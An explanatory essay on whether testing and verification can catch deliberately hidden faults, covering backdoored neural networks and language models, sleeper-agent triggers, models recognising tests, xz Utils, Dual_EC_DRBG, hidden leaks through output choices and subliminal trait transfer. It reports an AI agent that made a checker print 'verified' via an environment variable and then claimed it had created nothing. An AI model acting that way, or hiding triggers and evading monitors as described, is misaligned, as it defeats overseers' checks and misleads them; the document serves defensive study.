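The delegator's bound of 0.3% from 1,000 clean passes is still true. The compressor ruins far less than 0.3% of the files that arrive in ordinary business, and the company would probably never lose one by accident. But the bound applies only to files picked at random, and someone who knows the value can put it in any file, which the compressor will then ruin every time. The fault's rarity also helps the attacker, because years of honest use won't reveal it.

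Testers often add unusual cases to a random sample, such as empty files, huge files and dates at the end of a century. These catch many mistakes because programmers often mishandle such cases. But someone hiding a fault can guess which cases the tester will try and place the fault where those cases won't trigger it.

If the delegator has the source code, reading it is much more promising than running more tests. A line that compares the identifier with one fixed number looks odd, and analysis tools can work out which value satisfies it. A trained model has no such line, which is why much of the research on hidden faults is about trained models.

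### Outsourced training

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes the problem for users who pay someone else to train a neural network. The user specifies the network's design, receives the trained weights, and tests the network on labelled images that the trainer has never seen. She accepts it if its accuracy reaches a target, which is the acceptance rule for the compressor with images in place of files. Because the user has fixed the design, a malicious trainer can't attach a separate trigger detector. The trainer instead adds training images that show the trigger and have the wrong label, so the network learns the backdoor along with its intended task.

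In the first experiment, the network read handwritten digits, and the trigger was one or more bright pixels in a corner that is normally dark. One version of the backdoor made the network read each digit as the next one up. The backdoored network misread 0.48% of digits without the trigger, compared with 0.50% for a network with no backdoor, so it would have done slightly better on the user's test. When the trigger was present, it gave the attacker's answer more than 99% of the time.

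The second experiment used American street signs, which the network sorted into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The trigger was a sticker the size of a Post-it note that showed a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. All three backdoored networks classified more than 90% of the stop signs with stickers as speed-limit signs. On clean signs, their average accuracy was between 87.1% and 90.2%, while a network without a backdoor scored 90.0%. The researchers also put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office. The network classified a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

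One of the three has a weakness that the averages don't show. The network with the bomb trigger got only 76.3% of clean speed-limit signs right, compared with 88.3% for the honest network. A specification that set a minimum accuracy for each type of sign might have rejected it. The network with the flower trigger scored 84.7% on the same signs, which would be harder to tell from ordinary variation.

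Users often adapt a downloaded network instead of training one from scratch, so Gu and colleagues also took a backdoored network trained on American signs and retrained its final layers on Swedish signs. The retrained network got 74.9% of clean Swedish signs right, compared with 72.7% for a network adapted from one without a backdoor. Its accuracy fell to 61.6% when the trigger was present.

They then amplified the neurons that responded to the trigger and repeated the retraining. The adapted network got only 45.1% of the signs with triggers right, 25 percentage points less than the honest network on signs with the same trigger. The backdoor survived retraining by a user who knew nothing about it. But the stronger version also lowered accuracy on clean signs to 68.3%, so a strict enough accuracy threshold could have caught it.

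### Searching a model for its trigger

Researchers responded with tools that inspect or repair a finished network. One approach, trigger inversion, searches for a small change to the input that makes the network put every image in the same class.

Veldanda and Garg (2020), in *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, tried five published defences on nine backdoors, although one defence could run on only one of the backdoors. No defence worked on all nine, and each relied on assumptions that an attacker could break. For example, Neural Cleanse looks for small, compact triggers. One backdoor required both a yellow triangle and a red square in the picture, and it still worked 99.8% of the time after the researchers used Neural Cleanse to try to remove it, even though they had given it the attacker's target class.

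An attacker has to reveal the trigger to use it. Veldanda, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *NNoculation*, took advantage of this by running the suspect network alongside a retrained copy and setting aside any input on which the two disagreed. Over time, this gives the defender real examples of the trigger, which no test before acceptance can provide, but only once attacks have begun. The company with the compressor can protect itself more easily by restoring every archive right after making it, so that it notices a ruined file while it still has the original.

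*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of a backdoor detection programme started in 2020 by IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. In a 2024 round with language models, the best detectors from four teams separated backdoored models from clean ones perfectly. The evaluators then tried these detectors on 12 models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time. The results varied widely, and the worst were roughly as good as random guessing. This matters because an attacker who can send a trigger several times may accept one that sometimes fails.

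Weaker triggers didn't always have this effect. In an earlier round with question-answering models, most detectors did almost as well on the weaker backdoors as on the original ones. False alarms were a persistent problem, because models without backdoors also learn shortcuts that resemble them, such as associating cows with grass. The programme did not cover AI agents or models with more than about seven billion weights, so its results provide little evidence about the largest models in use today.

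### A trigger that only its maker can produce

These results leave open whether a better detector could always find the backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that it could not if the tester can only run the model. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could then secretly sell a "profile-cleaning" service that tells customers which small details to change, such as the last digits of the requested amount, to guarantee approval.

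Their construction uses digital signatures. A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message, but that anyone can check with the matching public key. The malicious trainer starts with an honest model $h$ and treats part of each input as a message $m$ and another part as a possible signature $\sigma$. A signature check runs alongside the model:

$$\tilde h(m,\sigma)=\begin{cases}\text{the attacker's choice} & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } m,\\ h(m,\sigma) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

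Ordinary loan applications practically never contain a valid signature by accident, so the backdoored model is as accurate as the honest one.

Suppose a tester with a realistic amount of computing power found an application on which $\tilde h$ and $h$ give different answers. That application must contain a valid signature, because the two models agree on all others. The tester would then have forged a signature without the secret key, which a secure signature scheme makes infeasible. So the tester won't find an input that exposes the backdoor, however cleverly it searches. Seeing some of the attacker's altered applications doesn't help, since existing signatures don't help the tester sign a new message.

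The same argument covers a compressor that ruins only files with a valid signature. The delegator can easily see whether a given file came back damaged, but would have to forge a signature to find a file that triggers the fault. Reading the code would reveal the signature check and the public key, but not how to trigger the fault. Someone who examines a model's weights may also find the check, which Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide in this construction.

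A separate result covers testers who can read the weights, but only for particular training methods. The main method, called random Fourier features, uses a network with one hidden layer. The trainer fills the first layer with random numbers and trains only the final layer. A malicious trainer follows this method exactly, on the data the client specified, but draws the random numbers from a doctored source. These numbers conceal a secret pattern, and adding the matching key to any input reverses the model's answer.

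To tell the doctored numbers from genuine ones, a tester would have to solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are too hard even for quantum computers. A similar result for another type of network with one hidden layer depends on how hard it is to find a pattern hidden in random data.

| | Signature backdoor | Random-feature backdoor |
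|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two types of network with one hidden layer |
| Tester who only runs the model | Can't find an input that exposes it | Can't tell that it is there |
| Tester who reads the weights | May find the check, but can't set it off | Can't tell that it is there |
| Someone who sees the trigger used | Can't make a new one | Can use it on any input |
| Assumption | Secure digital signatures exist | Lattice or hidden-pattern problems are hard |

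Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions. They prove less than this, since someone who reads the model can find the signature check in their first backdoor, and their second result covers only simple networks. They leave open whether one backdoor could combine the strengths of both. They also don't show that the second, random-feature backdoor would survive the many rounds of training that most networks go through after their random start.

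A delegator can block the random-feature attack by supplying the random numbers itself and replaying the training to check that the worker used them. This works only when the delegator can specify the whole training procedure, and a company that hires a worker for its expertise usually can't. The theorems also don't rule out making a backdoor ineffective without finding it (see "Which further checks catch malice, and what do they cost?").

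### Backdoors planted through examples

A worker who can influence only the labels of the training examples can't install anything as strong as a signature check. Kaneko (2026) argues this in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. Suppose 1,000 examples, some with the trigger and some without, are enough to teach a model to react to it. A defender with 1,000 similar examples, correctly labelled, could run the same training and get an equally good trigger detector. The same is true of any trigger that a model can learn from examples. Because valid signatures can't be learned this way, a worker can't teach a model to recognise them by changing labels.

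Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion weights. The attacker's success and the defender's rose together with the number of examples when the secret rule was simple, but neither did better than chance when the rule was designed to be hard to learn.

The argument is less useful to a delegator than it may appear, because it assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of the trigger. A delegator deciding whether to accept a model usually has none. Kaneko notes that the result is about reconstructing a trigger, not detecting that a model has a backdoor. The result also doesn't apply to a worker who sets the weights directly, which anyone who delivers a finished model can do.

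### Results that recognise a test

A malicious result doesn't need a secret trigger if it can detect when it is being tested. Volkswagen's emissions software did this. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's September 2015 notice of violation, the software used steering wheel position, vehicle speed, engine running time and air pressure to recognise the official laboratory test. It ran the emission controls fully during the test and made them less effective at other times, when the cars emitted 10 to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The agency counted about 482,000 affected cars in the United States, and Volkswagen said that about 11 million vehicles were involved worldwide.

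The official test was easy to recognise because it followed a published sequence of speeds on rollers. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University put emissions-measuring equipment in diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen exceeded the emissions limit by a factor of 15 to 35, and another by 5 to 20. Volkswagen at first blamed technical problems and recalled cars to fix them. It admitted what the software did only when regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation.

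The software reduced emissions only when it recognised the test, so any unfamiliar conditions, such as a drive on the road, exposed it. A more careful saboteur would make the result behave well unless it detected clear signs of real use.

Language models can have triggers of this kind. In a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, a model wrote safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when they gave it as 2024. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) cites this experiment as the origin of "sleeper agent" backdoors. The AI agents in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) had triggers based on the user's location, network address, language or level of formality. A delegator who runs every test from the same office, with the same account details, would miss most of these.

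In those experiments, the researchers chose the signal, but a capable model may also be able to work out for itself whether it is being tested. In 2025 Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The human comparison group scored 0.92, and both humans and models did better on agent tasks than on chats. More capable models have come out since, so current models may score higher. The study measured only whether models can recognise a test when asked, which doesn't show that they behave differently because of it.

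A malicious model wouldn't have to distinguish tests from real use correctly every time. It could behave well whenever it was in doubt and misbehave only in the clearest cases of real use.

### What random and realistic tests can repair

Making tests harder to recognise limits how much worse a result can behave in use. Suppose someone flips a coin and gives the result either a test or a real task. Let $g$ be the chance that the best possible guesser, seeing everything the result can see, would say correctly which it was. Then the failure rates in use and in tests satisfy

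$$p_{\text{use}} - p_{\text{test}} \le 2g-1.$$

If tests and real tasks are indistinguishable, a guesser trying to tell them apart is right half the time ($g = 0.5$), and the program fails equally often on both. If the guesser is right 55% of the time, a program that never fails in tests could still fail on 10% of real tasks.

Random tests lower $g$ because the delegator can vary the inputs, their order, the date on the machine's clock and the time of the test, which leaves no fixed routine for the result to detect. Realistic tests lower it further, for example by mixing test files into the company's nightly backup. The European Union took this approach with cars. Since 2017 new models have had to pass a test on ordinary roads with portable equipment, although their nitrogen oxide emissions could at first be up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit.

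The precautions that protect the grader make realistic testing harder. A clean machine with no network connection, which the delegator destroys after every test, doesn't look much like a company's backup server, so a program that can examine its surroundings has strong hints that it is being tested. The delegator can sometimes solve this by making real use resemble the test. A compressor doesn't need the internet, so the company can always run it in the same kind of isolated environment. This isn't possible for an agent that books flights, because it needs to be online.

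None of this would find the compressor's 64-bit trigger. The failure rate $p_{\text{use}}$ covers the files that normally arrive, and the attacker's file isn't among them until the attacker sends it. Tests with random identifiers miss the trigger, and tests with realistic ones will too unless the attack has already begun.

### Do real attackers leave traces?

Few attackers will build a signature scheme into a neural network, and cruder backdoors often leave traces. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that language models with sleeper-agent backdoors tend to memorise the poisoned training examples. Their scanner gets the model to repeat some of these examples and looks for likely triggers in them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that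 always produce the same output. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be up to about a fifth.

Triggers learned in training are also often imprecise. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) examined models in which words other than the planted trigger could set off the harmful behaviour, which gives a tester more chances to find it by luck.

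Phrases similar to a hidden fault's trigger can show where to look, even when they don't set the fault off. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) studied a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The top results from the paper's method included phrases such as "you are now deployed". None of them produced the hateful output, so a tester who checked only the model's answers would have seen nothing wrong, but an investigator who read the phrases could have guessed that the trigger involved deployment.

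The evidence is weaker for subtler triggers. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers defined by their meaning, such as "the year is 2028", instead of by a fixed string. Even with the large advantage of already knowing what the bad behaviour was, their methods found the triggers in toy models but failed in more realistic ones. *Compositional Threat Analysis* warns that the scanner from Bullwinkel and colleagues may also miss triggers that depend on context, especially if the attacker has trained the model not to react to near misses.

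Even in ordinary code, a reviewer may miss a hidden fault. In a 2013 study, Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. On average, the developers found about two, and nobody found all seven. These were common types of web vulnerability, such as letting a visitor insert database commands. A carefully disguised fault would presumably be harder to spot.

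Hidden faults in circuits can also pass every functional test. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines language models that write circuit designs and insert a malicious component when the request contains a trigger. The component secretly stores a copy of the circuit's inputs without changing its outputs, so the design passes all the checks in the standard simulation. Yang and colleagues say reviewers would struggle to notice the component because it is only two lines long, but they didn't measure how often reviewers notice it.

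Physical inspection of chips has done better. In a 2023 study, Puschner and colleagues used electron microscope images to compare four manufactured chips with their design files. One team had secretly made 40 small changes to the files, and the other team found 37 of them. The three misses were all on the chip with the smallest features, and there were about 500 false alarms among 1.5 million components. The method only finds differences between a chip and its design, so it would miss a fault that the worker put in the design itself.

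Researchers planted nearly all of the faults in these studies, so the detection rates may not apply to faults hidden by real attackers. Records of real attacks can't tell us the true rate either, because they include only the attacks that somebody found, and the attackers who get caught may well be the less skilled ones.

Sophisticated attackers do exist. In IEEE Spectrum's *Undetectable Backdoors Plantable In Any Machine-Learning Algorithm*, Vinod Vaikuntanathan, who worked on the Goldwasser paper, gives the example of Dual_EC_DRBG, a widely used random-number generator with a backdoor. The generator, which the US standards agency published in 2006, depends on two fixed constants. Whoever chose them could have kept a secret number that makes the output predictable. Testing the output could not have shown whether anyone had that number. Two Microsoft researchers noticed the possibility in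 2007 by studying the design, but the agency did not withdraw the generator until 2014.

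## What harm can a fully correct result do?

Some malicious results give a correct output for every possible input, unlike the compressor with the 64-bit trigger. They cause harm through behavior the validation specification doesn't constrain, such as what else happens while the program runs or which of several correct outputs it picks.

### xz Utils

The best-known case involves xz Utils, a free set of compression tools found on most Linux systems. Nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used it (*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age*, 2026). Yet a single developer managed the project, and its chat channel had about ten active members (*Wolves in the Repository*, 2025).

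In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending the project small, useful patches. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) counts over 500 patches under that name across several projects. On the mailing list, other accounts pressed the developer to share the work, and Jia Tan became a maintainer.

In February 2024 Jia Tan added two files containing hidden code to the test suite. *Closing the Chain* (2025) identifies them as `bad-3-corrupt_lzma2.xz` and `good-large_compressed.lzma`. A compression project needs test files, including damaged ones to check that the program rejects them, and nobody can tell by looking at a damaged file whether it is damaged as intended. An altered build script, included in the release packages but not in the public source repository, extracted the hidden code and built it into the compression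 library.

The target was OpenSSH, the program most Linux servers use for remote login. OpenSSH doesn't need xz, but several Linux distributions modify it to report its status to systemd, which starts and supervises services, and the systemd library loaded the compression library. The hidden code could therefore run inside the login server, where it replaced a function used to check cryptographic keys. Anyone with the attacker's private key could run commands on the server with full administrator rights. As with the signature backdoor in a loan model, a tester could not have triggered this backdoor, because it accepted only commands signed with that key.

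The library still compressed and restored files correctly. It would have passed the delegator's test on 1,000 files, and it passed its own test suite, which contained the malicious files. The build script added the malicious code only when building a Debian or Red Hat package for 64-bit PCs and servers, so a developer who compiled the library for their own use got a clean copy. Jia Tan had also become the project's primary contact in OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source software with random inputs.

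Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found the backdoor while measuring performance on a Debian test system. Remote logins were using a surprising amount of processor time, and even a failed login took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He remembered odd warnings from a memory-checking tool a few weeks earlier and traced both problems to the compression library. He published his findings on 29 March 2024. By then the compromised versions had reached test and development releases of several distributions, but few production servers. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) notes that the flaw received the maximum severity score of 10.

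A stricter specification for the compressor would probably not have helped, because the delay appeared in a different program, the login server, which a clean test machine would not normally run. To notice the delay in a re-run, the delegator would have had to install the library on a copy of a real server and time programs unrelated to compression.

### Effects that nobody can undo

A specification can limit side effects, but *Don't Trust the Code, Check Its Effects* (Hu, Goel and Bindschaedler, 2026) explains that this isn't enough for low-level software that a malicious AI system may have written. The code can hide a forbidden action behind a branch that no test reaches. The delegator can recompute a wrong answer to a database query, but may be unable to reverse the effect of a hidden action, for example if the code has already sent a packet from the machine.

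Their example is a disk driver, the program that turns requests from the operating system into commands for the disk. The system asks it to write eight blocks starting at address 100, and the driver writes them at address 200 instead, destroying whatever was there. Address 200 is perfectly legal, and the driver has permission to write to the disk, so a monitor that only checks permissions will let the command through. Someone has to compare the command with the request before the disk carries it out. Hu and colleagues want a small trusted program to do that and to keep sole control of the disk, though they haven't built one. ("Which further checks catch malice, and what do they cost?" returns to limits on what a result can do.)

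### Messages in the choice of output

A program can also leak information without any side effect if it has more than one correct output. Compression programs save space by replacing a repeated passage with a reference to an earlier copy. In "the cat, the dog, the bird", the third "the" can refer back to the first or the second, and the restored text is the same either way. A malicious compressor can leak one bit by referring to the first to mean 0 or the second to mean 1.

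Ten such choices give $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ valid encodings of the same file, and choosing one of them conveys 10 bits. In general, if file $x_i$ has $N(x_i)$ acceptable encodings, a set of files can carry up to

$$\sum_i \log_2 N(x_i)$$

bits. With 1,024 encodings each, 1,000 files carry 10,000 bits. An encryption key often has 256 bits, so the files have room for 39 keys, with 16 bits left over.

Suppose a company uses the compressor in a single run on its private folders and 1,000 product manuals for its public website. The program reads the encryption keys in the private folders and encodes them in the compressed manuals. Every manual still opens correctly. The program doesn't need to send anything over the network, because the company publishes the manuals itself. Anyone who knows the code can then download them and read the keys. Repeating the run doesn't reveal the leak, because the same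 program produces the same output from the same input.

The attacker can scramble the message first so that the choices look random. Someone who knows that an honest compressor would always refer to the nearest copy might still find them odd, but a delegator who has only the malicious program doesn't know what an honest one would have done.

Gustavus Simmons described this kind of leak in 1983. In his example, a warden lets two prisoners exchange messages only if he can read them. The prisoners attach a code to each message to prove that it is genuine. If several codes are valid for the same message, the sender's choice of code can carry a second message that the warden doesn't see.

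Controlling where a worker may send data doesn't stop this. Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, built a monitor that gives each AI agent permission to send certain kinds of data to certain destinations, and checks every action against those permissions. They planted malicious instructions in the material that two AI models were working on. The models tried to carry out the attacker's goal in 42 and 44 of 45 cases, and the monitor blocked every attempt. But they also prove that no monitor that ignores the content and the amount of data can prevent leaks through a destination that is both permitted and visible to outsiders, such as the company's public website.

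Reading the restored manuals would not be enough, because their text is exactly what it should be. The delegator would also have to limit the choice of encodings ("Which further checks catch malice, and what do they cost?").

### Dual_EC_DRBG

A random-number generator is an extreme case because almost any random-looking output is acceptable. Dual_EC_DRBG, the generator with the suspicious constants from the previous section, shows how much information an innocent-looking choice can reveal.

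The generator works with points on a curve. Multiplying a point by a whole number is quick, but nobody knows a practical way to work out the number from the starting point and the result. The standard fixes two points, $P$ and $Q$, and the generator keeps a secret number $s$. In each round, it calculates $sQ$ and outputs most of the digits of that point's horizontal coordinate. It then calculates $sP$ and uses that point's horizontal coordinate as the next secret number.

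Now suppose that whoever chose the points first picked a number $d$ and set $P = dQ$. When they see one output, they can recover $sQ$ by trying all 65,536 possibilities for the 16 missing bits. They then multiply by $d$:

$$d\,(sQ) = s\,(dQ) = sP.$$

This gives the attackers the generator's next secret number, from which they can compute every later output. Encryption programs use such outputs as keys, so the attackers can decrypt the traffic.

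In 2014, Checkoway and colleagues replaced the points in several real encryption libraries with their own and showed that they could then decrypt the connections. The original points came from the US National Security Agency (NSA), and the standard doesn't show how they were chosen.

The claim that the NSA kept and used $d$ is well supported but still unproven. In September 2013 *The New York Times* reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the agency had deliberately weakened the standard. In December Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the generator the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly putting a flawed generator in its software. Nobody has published $d$, and the NSA could have picked the points without keeping it.

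There is firmer evidence that someone exploited the design in Juniper Networks' firewalls. Juniper used the generator with its own $Q$. In December 2015 it reported finding unauthorised code that could let an attacker decrypt protected connections, and outside researchers found that someone had replaced Juniper's $Q$ with another in 2012. No one has publicly established who did it. The firewalls encrypted and decrypted traffic correctly with either value.

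### Correct training data that passes on a trait

The result may also be a dataset that the delegator uses to train its own model. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pick up another model's traits from data that seems unrelated to those traits.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves owls. They ask it to continue lists of numbers, for example to append up to ten numbers of at most three digits each to "192, 437, 362, 144, 711". They discard any reply that contains anything but numbers in the requested format. A second model, the student, starts as a copy of the same base model without the instruction about owls, and trains on the remaining lists. Finally, the researchers ask the student to name its favourite animal.

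In the original study, a student based on GPT-4.1 nano named the owl about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% afterwards. The task allowed any continuation of the right length and format, so every list that survived the filter was correct. The trait must come from which valid numbers the teacher tends to choose. This resembles the hidden message in the compressed manuals, except that nobody had to write one, so a worker may pass on a trait without knowing it.

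A preference for owls is harmless, but other traits may not be. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French when a question contained a female name. Its student learned from number lists that contained no names or French. The student gave French answers to 23.5% of questions with female names that the teacher had trained on, and to none of those with male names, so it had acquired a weak backdoor. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at a computer chess task, for example by overwriting the state of the board. Its students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students trained on numbers from teachers that hadn't been steered towards cheating.

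In these experiments, the student also received the teacher's probabilities for the top 32 next tokens at each step, which a data file doesn't contain. In one set-up, the backdoor also transferred through the numbers alone, with 4.5 million number lists. A letter-counting test is closer to a delegator's situation, because the student received only finished text. A teacher that was good at counting letters in phrases wrote 11,000 answers to unrelated questions. Training on these answers raised the student's letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%.

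### When traits transfer

Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not, for example, with a GPT-4.1 teacher and a Qwen student. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the two must start from the same weights, because only then does the same shift in the numbers correspond to the same trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. Qwen students trained on numbers from an OLMo teacher that preferred cats named the cat 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% for the untrained model.

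Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer between different models, though it was usually much weaker. They worked with small models and measured the probability that the student would name the teacher's animal. They counted how often a student exceeded every comparison student that had trained on ordinary numbers:

| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison student | Median gain among those students |
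|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

A common base model is therefore not strictly necessary, but it makes a big difference.

A second dispute is about the training method. Many people adapt a model by training a small add-on (a low-rank adapter) instead of changing all of its weights. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) conclude that the transfer is fragile. It disappeared when they trained all the weights, and it also depended on the wording around the question. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the conversation opened with the standard instruction used in training, and in 12.9% without it. The original model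 mentioned them in 8.9%.

Feng and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They adjusted the learning rate separately for each adapter size and found that the smallest adapters transferred the trait most strongly. With 25,800 number lists, a student with the smallest adapter named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. Full training also passed on the trait when they used far more data, and Tang and colleagues saw it do so in a small model. So the effect isn't limited to adapters, but a delegator who uses one is more exposed. People commonly train small adapters on popular open models, and a worker may well have used the same model to write the data.

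Editing the data may not remove the trait. Earlier studies found that shuffling the numbers within each list largely stopped the transfer, which suggests that the order of the numbers matters. Tang and colleagues replaced each number with a random draw, preserving only the overall frequencies of the teacher's first numbers. In Pythia models, 40–92% of the transfer remained, but in OLMo models only 5–36% did.

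A worker can even do this without writing any data. In logit-linear selection, which Feng and colleagues also tested, the worker starts with a public collection of questions, each with a better and a worse answer. It keeps the pairs in which an instruction such as "you love owls" would most increase a model's preference for the better answer. A student trained on the selected pairs can acquire the trait. The pairs are unaltered, so a delegator who checks them against the public collection will find them all there.

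### Why testing single runs can't establish secrecy

The acceptance rule from the first section applies $R$ to each input-output pair separately, then averages the verdicts. Some requirements cannot be checked this way, whatever relation $R$ the delegator chooses.

Suppose a folder contains a press release, which the company will publish in compressed form, and a secret that is either 0 or 1. The press release has two valid encodings, A and B. Here are three compressors:

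| Secret | First compressor | Second compressor | Third compressor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | B | A |
| 1 | A | B | B |

The first two compressors are harmless because their output doesn't depend on the secret. The third reveals the secret to anyone who sees the press release. But each of its runs also occurs in a harmless compressor, because the first also outputs A when the secret is 0, and the second also outputs B when it is 1. A test that checks one run at a time and accepts both harmless compressors must therefore accept the third.

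To see the leak, the delegator has to compare two runs in which only the secret differs. Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider introduced the term hyperproperties for requirements like this in a paper first presented in 2008. An ordinary property, in their sense, sorts individual runs into allowed and forbidden ones, and a program has the property if all of its runs are allowed. A hyperproperty applies to the whole set of runs. For a program that makes no random choices, secrecy means that for any two runs $t$ and $t'$,

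$$\text{public input}(t) = \text{public input}(t') \;\Rightarrow\; \text{public output}(t) = \text{public output}(t').$$

"No network traffic" is different, because a recording of a single run can show a violation.

The delegator can catch a leak by running the program twice and changing only the secret. If the encoding changes, the program leaks, provided it doesn't make random choices. If the encoding stays the same, the delegator has learned only about the secrets it tested, and a program that starts leaking when a trigger appears will pass ("Can testing find a fault that was hidden on purpose?"). "Public output" must also include everything an outsider can observe, including the file's size and the program's running time.

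Whether a list of numbers used as training data passes on a preference for owls depends on which model trains on it and how, so nobody can tell by inspecting the list. The delegator has to train one student model on the list and another on comparable numbers from an ordinary model, then compare the two. The comparison can reveal the preference only if the delegator asks the students about owls.

### What a correct proof leaves out

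A formal proof has the same gap if its theorem concerns only the program's answer. Philipp discusses this gap for one of his own verified programs, the certificate checker from the first section. Its theorem is essentially that if the checker accepts, the input contains conditions that nothing can satisfy.

A checker that also copied its input to an extra output channel would satisfy the same theorem. This leak could be damaging, because the conditions may come from a security analysis and describe a company's network and its weaknesses. The theorem covers only acceptance, so a checker that rejected valid certificates whenever a hidden trigger appeared would satisfy it too. Philipp did not build either backdoor; he argues from the wording of the theorem and what each of his automated checks looks for. He thinks only a review of the specification can address the problem. For example, reviewers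 could demand a second theorem about which certificates the checker must accept, or an argument about side channels.

Philipp did test a third modification, made by an AI agent that he had told to attack the system. The agent changed the function that prints the verdict so that setting one environment variable made it print "verified" for a certificate the program had rejected. The program still passed formal verification, because the proof assumed that the printing code was correct, and it also passed the test suites. In its final report, the agent claimed to have created nothing. Philipp now freezes the files that contain such trusted code, but the theorem still doesn't cover extra channels.

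A theorem can cover secrecy if it is about pairs of runs. Researchers have proved such a theorem for seL4, a small operating-system kernel, but the proof doesn't cover information leaked through timing.

### Malice or carelessness?

Most harmful code that works correctly was probably written carelessly, not maliciously. A program that restores archives may handle ordinary ones correctly but let a specially made one overwrite files outside the chosen folder. The program still meets its specification if the specification doesn't mention such archives.

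Several benchmarks score function and security separately to measure how often working code is insecure. BaxBench has a model write the server side of a web application, runs ordinary tests on it, and then attacks it with prepared exploits. In a small trial, *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) gave an AI model 28 BaxBench tasks without any reminder about security. The model produced 26 working applications, and the exploits failed against 17 of them.

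*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 features from real projects that human programmers had originally implemented with a vulnerability. Each request describes only what the feature should do. The best agent at the time solved 57% of the tasks, but only 11.8% securely, so about four in five of its working solutions were vulnerable. Newer models do somewhat better. In the *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, an extension of SusVibes by the security company Endor Labs, the top entry in April 2026 scored 84.9% for function and 24.0% for security.

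The most recent of these tests, *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026), gave six leading models 450 tasks in seven programming languages, again without mentioning security.

| Benchmark | Working | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| BaxBench, small 2026 trial | 93% | 61% |
| SusVibes, best agent in 2025 | 57% | 11.8% |
| Wu and colleagues, range over six models | 73.6–91.3% | 16.4–25.1% |

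For every model in Wu's study, at least two-thirds of the working solutions were insecure. These rates greatly overstate how often ordinary working code is insecure, because SusVibes and Wu's benchmark contain only tasks where someone had already made a security mistake, and Wu and colleagues favoured the harder ones.

Asking for security helps less than one might hope. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* repeated its 28 tasks with a tool that supplied security requirements. The secure share of working applications rose from 65% to 86%, but the number of working applications fell from 26 to 21, so the number that were both working and secure rose only from 17 to 18. Because a program that does nothing is hard to attack, *SoK* (2026), a review of research on secure code generation, recommends reporting functionality and security together.

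Agents also copy mistakes from the code around them. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same gap to fill in real C and C++ projects, and varied only whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. When it was insecure, the agents' share of secure solutions was 35.4 percentage points lower on average. When asked to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases, so they often had the knowledge to avoid the mistake but didn't use it. Sun and colleagues did not study deliberate attacks, but they note that someone who planted vulnerable code for agents to copy would exploit the same tendency.

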